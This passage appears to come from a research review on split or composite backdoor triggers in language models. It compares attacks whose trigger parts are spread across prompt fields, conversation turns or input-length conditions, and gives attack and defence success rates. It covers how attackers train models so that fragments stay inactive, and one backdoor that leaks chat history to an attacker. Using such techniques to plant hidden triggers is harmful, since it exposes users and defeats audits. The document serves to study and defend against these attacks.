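8. If the claim is that a backdoor lasts, or that a defence makes it fade, look for the number of purely honest rounds before the measurement.
9. Prefer results for individual seeds. Split attacks on small networks often either worked or failed completely, and an average of 40% could describe two successes and three failures.

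## Experiments with triggers spread across a prompt or conversation

The parts of a text trigger can be words or conditions such as length, and they can be spread across separate prompt fields or successive turns of a conversation. An attacker who wants the backdoor to activate only when every part is present has to rule out more incomplete versions of the trigger than with fixed patches in an image, because words can also appear in the wrong place.

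Suppose a trigger has n words, each meant for its own field. Each word can be absent or appear in any of the n fields, which gives (n + 1)ⁿ arrangements. One is the complete trigger and another contains no trigger words. The other (n + 1)ⁿ − 2 should leave the backdoor inactive, which is 7 arrangements for two words, 62 for three and 623 for four. If the words couldn't move between fields, there would be only 2, 6 and 14.

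### Two words in two prompt fields

Huang and colleagues tested their composite attack mainly with two words, one in the instruction and one in the input. They assumed the attacker trains the model and then hands it over, so the defender never sees the training data. In one experiment, the model sorted short messages into six emotions, and the attack was meant to make it answer "joy" when both words appeared.

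Huang and colleagues first added correctly labelled training examples that contained only one of the words. The model still answered "joy" when both words appeared in the same field, although no training example had that arrangement. It had learned to respond to the two words almost regardless of their position. The researchers then added correctly labelled examples with both words in the instruction, both in the message, or the two words swapped.

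With these additions, the attack uses more altered examples than its poisoning rate indicates, because that rate includes only examples with the complete trigger. By default, there are as many examples of each of the five correctly labelled kinds as there are poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the altered examples therefore amount to 18% of the original training set. An attacker who only contributes data to somebody else's training set would find it harder to hide so many examples.

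The table shows how often three sizes of the LLaMA model answered "joy". The last column gives the highest rate among the five arrangements with misplaced words.

| Model | Poisoning rate | Both words in place | Instruction word alone | Message word alone | Misplaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1% | 28.1% | 0.1% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| 7B | 3% | 100% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 13B | 1% | 70.0% | 17.0% | 4.8% | 24.4% |
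| 13B | 3% | 89.9% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 30B | 1% | 50.8% | 0.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| 30B | 3% | 96.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 30B | 5% | 50.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 30B | 10% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

At a rate of 3%, all three models meet Lian and colleagues' thresholds for requiring both words. None of the 60 federated image models they classified met those thresholds. The evidence here also covers every incomplete version of the trigger, since a two-part trigger has only two.

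The correctly labelled examples seem to be the reason. When Huang and colleagues halved the number of these examples for another model, GPT-J-6B, the instruction word alone worked 35% of the time, up from 3%. Using too few poisoned examples had a similar effect. In the 30B model at a poisoning rate of 1%, the message word alone worked 39% of the time and both words together only 51%.

The training also looks unstable, because the attack's success rate on the 30B model dropped from 96.5% to 50.3% when the researchers poisoned more examples. They suspect that such models learn too much from the correctly labelled examples. They repeated each evaluation three times but don't describe repeating the training, so the drop could also come from one unlucky training run. Their conclusion that larger models are harder to attack depends on the same figures, and at a 3% poisoning rate the 30B model was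 easier to attack than the 13B model.

All this evidence comes from triggers with two parts. Huang and colleagues expect the attack to extend to more parts, but they note that it would be hard to prevent every false activation with many fields.

### When one part outweighs the other

Huang and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions about pictures. The trigger combined a red patch in the picture with a word in the question. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the complete trigger succeeded more than 92% of the time, and either part alone succeeded less than 10% of the time. With fewer poisoned examples, the word alone sometimes succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the patch alone almost never worked. The researchers suggest that a meaningful word leaves a stronger trace in a language model than a plain red square.

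*MetaBackdoor* describes the same problem in its attack that requires both a minimum input length and a particular token (the unit of text a language model processes) at the start of the input. Length can act as a trigger because language models encode the position of every token.

The training data covered all four combinations of the two conditions, the presence of a token and a minimum input length, and the model was supposed to give the attacker's output only when both held. However, it began to give that output when the token appeared in inputs that were too short. The token is either present or absent, but length changes gradually, and the model represents an input just below the threshold in nearly the same way as one just above it. The token therefore influenced the output more than length did, and the backdoor partly became an ordinary single-trigger one.

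Adding more correctly labelled examples near the threshold largely corrected this, and the token then had almost no effect on shorter inputs. The paper gives a curve for inputs with the token but no matching result for long inputs without it, so the test of the two conditions is incomplete.

### When a fragment is enough

Fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor quite well if the training data include no correctly labelled examples of incomplete triggers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two-word names such as "James Bond" as triggers for three models with two to three billion parameters. Each name appeared in 150 poisoned examples, and the training data the paper describes include no correctly labelled examples with half a name.

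Training one model on all three trigger names didn't weaken any of them. Each name's attack success rate was within two percentage points of its rate in a model trained on that name alone. The results were similar for the image triggers with a shared target.

The researchers then tested whether it matters how similar the triggers are. A language model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. They trained one model on "James Bond" plus names with very similar embeddings, and another on "James Bond" plus less similar names. These are the ASRs for LLaMA 3.2-3B:

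| Test input | Trained on "James Bond" only | With very similar names | With less similar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete name | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| One token between the words | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Two tokens between the words | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| Twenty tokens between the words | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

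The models misclassify about 20% of inputs without any trigger, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 43% for half a name is only about 23 points above the normal error rate, though it still counts as partial composition. In Gemma 2-2B, training on very similar names raised the ASR of "James" alone from 50% to 80.1%, just enough for it to count as an independently effective part.

Adding less similar names had almost no effect, so extra poisoned examples don't explain these gains. Similar names probably teach the model to respond to a region of its embedding space instead of one exact phrase. In a model trained only on "James Bond", replacing a word with a similar one, such as "James" with "Jim", preserved part of the effect, while reversing the two words weakened it considerably.

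A filter that looks for an exact phrase could therefore miss many inputs that still activate the backdoor. The variety of working inputs also gives a defender who is searching for the trigger more chances to find one.

### Searching for the parts

A trigger is harder to recover when its fragments have no effect by themselves. If a trigger consists of two words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and each word has some effect alone, a defender can find them one at a time with at most 60,000 tests. If neither word has an effect alone, the defender may have to test all 900 million ordered pairs.

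Practical methods for finding triggers don't test every word, but they still need some sign that a guess is partly correct. If the backdoor activates only when all parts of the trigger are present, the model's answers don't provide that sign. Its internal activations might, since the model has to detect each word before it can combine them.

BAIT, a scanner for language models, avoids the problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In the *MetaBackdoor* tests, it failed on models with a length trigger, finding either nothing meaningful or unrelated text. Those tests used the length condition alone, so they are weak evidence of how BAIT would handle two trigger words.

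### Filtering words and inputs

Huang and colleagues tried three defences that check inputs while the model is in use:

- ONION removes words that make a text much less predictable. It removed none of the trigger words from the instructions and 12.1% of those from the messages.
- IMBERT uses the model's own attention scores to find and remove suspicious words. The ASR stayed above 95%.
- STRIP, which they adapted to blend only the pictures, caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. They suggest that the question often determines the answer whatever the picture shows.

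They didn't test these defences on a single-word trigger, so splitting the trigger may not be why the defences failed. Their own measure of stealth, perplexity (how unpredictable the text is), suggests that splitting has a limited benefit. In the emotion task, one trigger word raised the instruction's perplexity by about 505 and two raised it by about 1,601, so moving one of the two words to another field makes the instruction less suspicious. But a single-word trigger in the instruction would also raise its perplexity by about 505, and it would leave the message unchanged.

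A check that adds text to an input can accidentally supply part of the trigger. In the *MetaBackdoor* tests, STRIP mixed each input with about 60 tokens of other text, and the backdoor activated at 90 tokens. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the entropy of the model's next token was about the same as in a clean model (1.04 compared with 0.98). For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the added text always took the total past the threshold, and the entropy fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. If a backdoor needs both a word and a minimum length, STRIP might expose it in a short input that contains only the word. If the trigger is an exact length, the added text would make an input of that length too long to activate the backdoor.

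### Watching an adapter's activations

LoRAScan, the method of Obidov and colleagues, looks inside the model. It applies to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to specialise a language model. At each place where it attaches, the adapter compresses the model's internal signal into a short vector. Obidov and colleagues found that triggers produce unusually large activations there, concentrated in a few tokens. They measure this with

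s = M · log(1 + M / ā)

where M is the largest activation among the prompt's tokens and ā is the average.

In an invented prompt of 50 tokens, let every ordinary token have an activation of 1:

| Prompt | M | ā | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| One trigger word with an activation of 10 | 10 | 1.18 | 22.5 |
| Two trigger words with an activation of 10 each | 10 | 1.36 | 21.2 |
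| Two trigger words with an activation of 5 each | 5 | 1.16 | 8.3 |

A second spike hardly changes the score, however far apart the two trigger words are. Splitting the trigger helps the attacker only if it makes the spikes smaller. A length condition might produce no spike, because it has no token of its own.

Before using an adapter, the defender sets up LoRAScan by running 40 clean prompts through the adapter and selecting the 5% of attachment points where the score varies least. LoRAScan then rejects any later prompt whose average score at those points is far above the clean range. Obidov and colleagues tested it on 75 adapters with backdoors from five attacks, including one with a composite trigger whose parts must appear in a set order. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts, compared with 72.1% for ONION, and wrongly rejected 3.4% of clean prompts.

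Obidov and colleagues report these rates for all five attacks together. The composite trigger accounts for 2,495 prompts, a fifth of the total, and LoRAScan missed about 188 prompts overall. Even if every missed prompt contained the composite trigger, LoRAScan still rejected about 92% of the prompts with that trigger. The composite trigger therefore didn't defeat the method, though it might have been somewhat harder to detect than the single triggers.

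To use LoRAScan, a defender needs the adapter's weights and access to the model's activations, so someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use it. Obidov and colleagues also warn that attackers could train adapters to produce smaller spikes.

### Removing a composite backdoor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, tested composite triggers alongside single ones. Their defence has two steps:

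1. The defender trains a clean copy of the original model on a small set of clean data and merges it with the suspect model. In the simplest version, each merged weight is t · clean + (1 − t) · suspect, where t is a number between 0 and 1. By default, Lethe uses a curved version of this average.
2. For each prompt, the defender adds dictionary definitions of its main words, to draw the model's response away from the trigger.

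The table compares Lethe with other methods on the emotion task. The single trigger comes from BadEdit, an attack that changes a small number of the model's weights directly. BEEAR is another defence that fine-tunes the model.

| Defence | Llama-2, composite | Llama-2, single | DeepSeek-R1, composite | DeepSeek-R1, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 8.7% | 96.2% | 11.5% |
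| Fine-pruning | 14.0% | 38.1% | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| NAD | 17.1% | 37.9% | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| BEEAR | 83.4% | 3.7% | 14.1% | 9.2% |
| Lethe | 3.1% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The composite backdoor was not consistently harder to remove than the single-trigger one. Fine-tuning almost completely failed against it, but fine-pruning worked better against the composite trigger than the single one in both models. Lethe worked well against both.

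The two attacks also plant the backdoor differently. The composite attack trains the model on many poisoned examples, while BadEdit needs only about 15, and fine-tuning may overwrite such a small edit more easily. The table therefore can't show how much of fine-tuning's failure comes from splitting the trigger.

Obidov and colleagues' results suggest that this failure isn't a general property of composite triggers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models that already had backdoors, which made the models refuse harmless requests or express negative sentiment. After fine-tuning, 1.2% and 1.3% of 1,000 triggered prompts still produced the attacker's output, compared with 100% before. In each test, 200 of the prompts contained composite triggers, so the attack success rate for these triggers was at most 6.5%, even if they accounted for all the successful attacks. The tasks and training methods differed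 from those of Chen and colleagues, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

Most of Lethe's effect comes from merging the models. On Llama-2, merging alone reduced the composite trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to 12.9%, while the dictionary definitions alone left it at 98.2%. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipates the merge and subtracts a clean model's weights in advance. Against this attacker, the ASR with Lethe was 9% to 15% across five models.

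Lethe requires full access to the suspect model, the original model it came from, and clean data equal to about 10% of the training set. The published attack success rates are for the complete trigger, so they don't measure whether either word works alone after the repair.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested a different repair on the LLaMA model with three very similar names. They compared its weights with a clean model's and found the largest changes in the embeddings and the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They reset selected layers to their original values and retrained them on the training data without the poison:

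| Layers retrained | Share of parameters | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.3% |
| Embeddings | 12% | 86.6% |
| Late feed-forward layers | 49% | 49.3% |
| Early feed-forward layers | 49% | 34.5% |
| All feed-forward layers | 66% | 26.8% |
| Embeddings and all feed-forward layers | 78% | 23.0% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.6% |

Retraining 78% of the parameters removed nearly all of the backdoor, since clean inputs already have an error rate of about 20%. But this is only modestly less work than retraining the whole model, which a defender who has the original model and a clean version of the training set could do instead. The ASRs are averages for complete names, so they don't show whether fragments or separated words still work as triggers after repairs that retrain fewer parameters.

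### Parts in different turns of a conversation

Tong and colleagues spread the parts of a trigger over several turns of a conversation. DTBA, an attack on chat models that Chen and colleagues included in their tests, does the same. Its trigger can be a pair of topics, one harmless and one harmful, instead of fixed words. The attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer.

| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CleanGen | BEEAR | Lethe |
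|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 65.0% | 22.0% | 24.5% | 52.0% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Llama-2 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 55.0% | 85.0% | 11.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |

CleanGen checks each token the model generates against a clean reference model and replaces suspicious tokens. It worked best on DeepSeek-R1, while fine-pruning worked best on Llama-2 and Lethe worked best on GPT2-XL. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues used 100 test samples, which makes a rate near 10% uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

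With the Lethe defence, DTBA still had an attack success rate of 8% to 16%, compared with at most 4% for two other attacks on the same chat task. DTBA's multi-turn trigger may be harder to remove, but a poorly safeguarded model can also give harmful answers without a trigger, so the backdoor may not cause all of the remaining successes.

A conversation can grow long enough to complete a trigger without the attacker doing anything. *MetaBackdoor* tested a model backdoored to send the chat history to an attacker once the conversation is long enough. The model produced a message with the correct history in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of those over 700. The last figure comes from only 32 conversations. If the backdoor also required a particular word, a user could activate it by typing that word late in a long chat.

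A filter that checks each turn separately never checks the parts of a multi-turn trigger together. But a chat model usually receives the earlier turns again with each new message, so a defender can check the whole conversation. LoRAScan could work this way in principle, but none of the five attacks in Obidov and colleagues' tests uses a multi-turn trigger.

### Evidence from deployed systems

These experiments all used backdoors that researchers had planted. *MetaBackdoor* tested models with publicly available weights, not deployed commercial systems, and the 75 adapters in Obidov and colleagues' tests came from a research benchmark. None of these language-model studies reports a split trigger in a system that people were using, but none searched deployed systems for one, so their results are little evidence of how common such triggers are.
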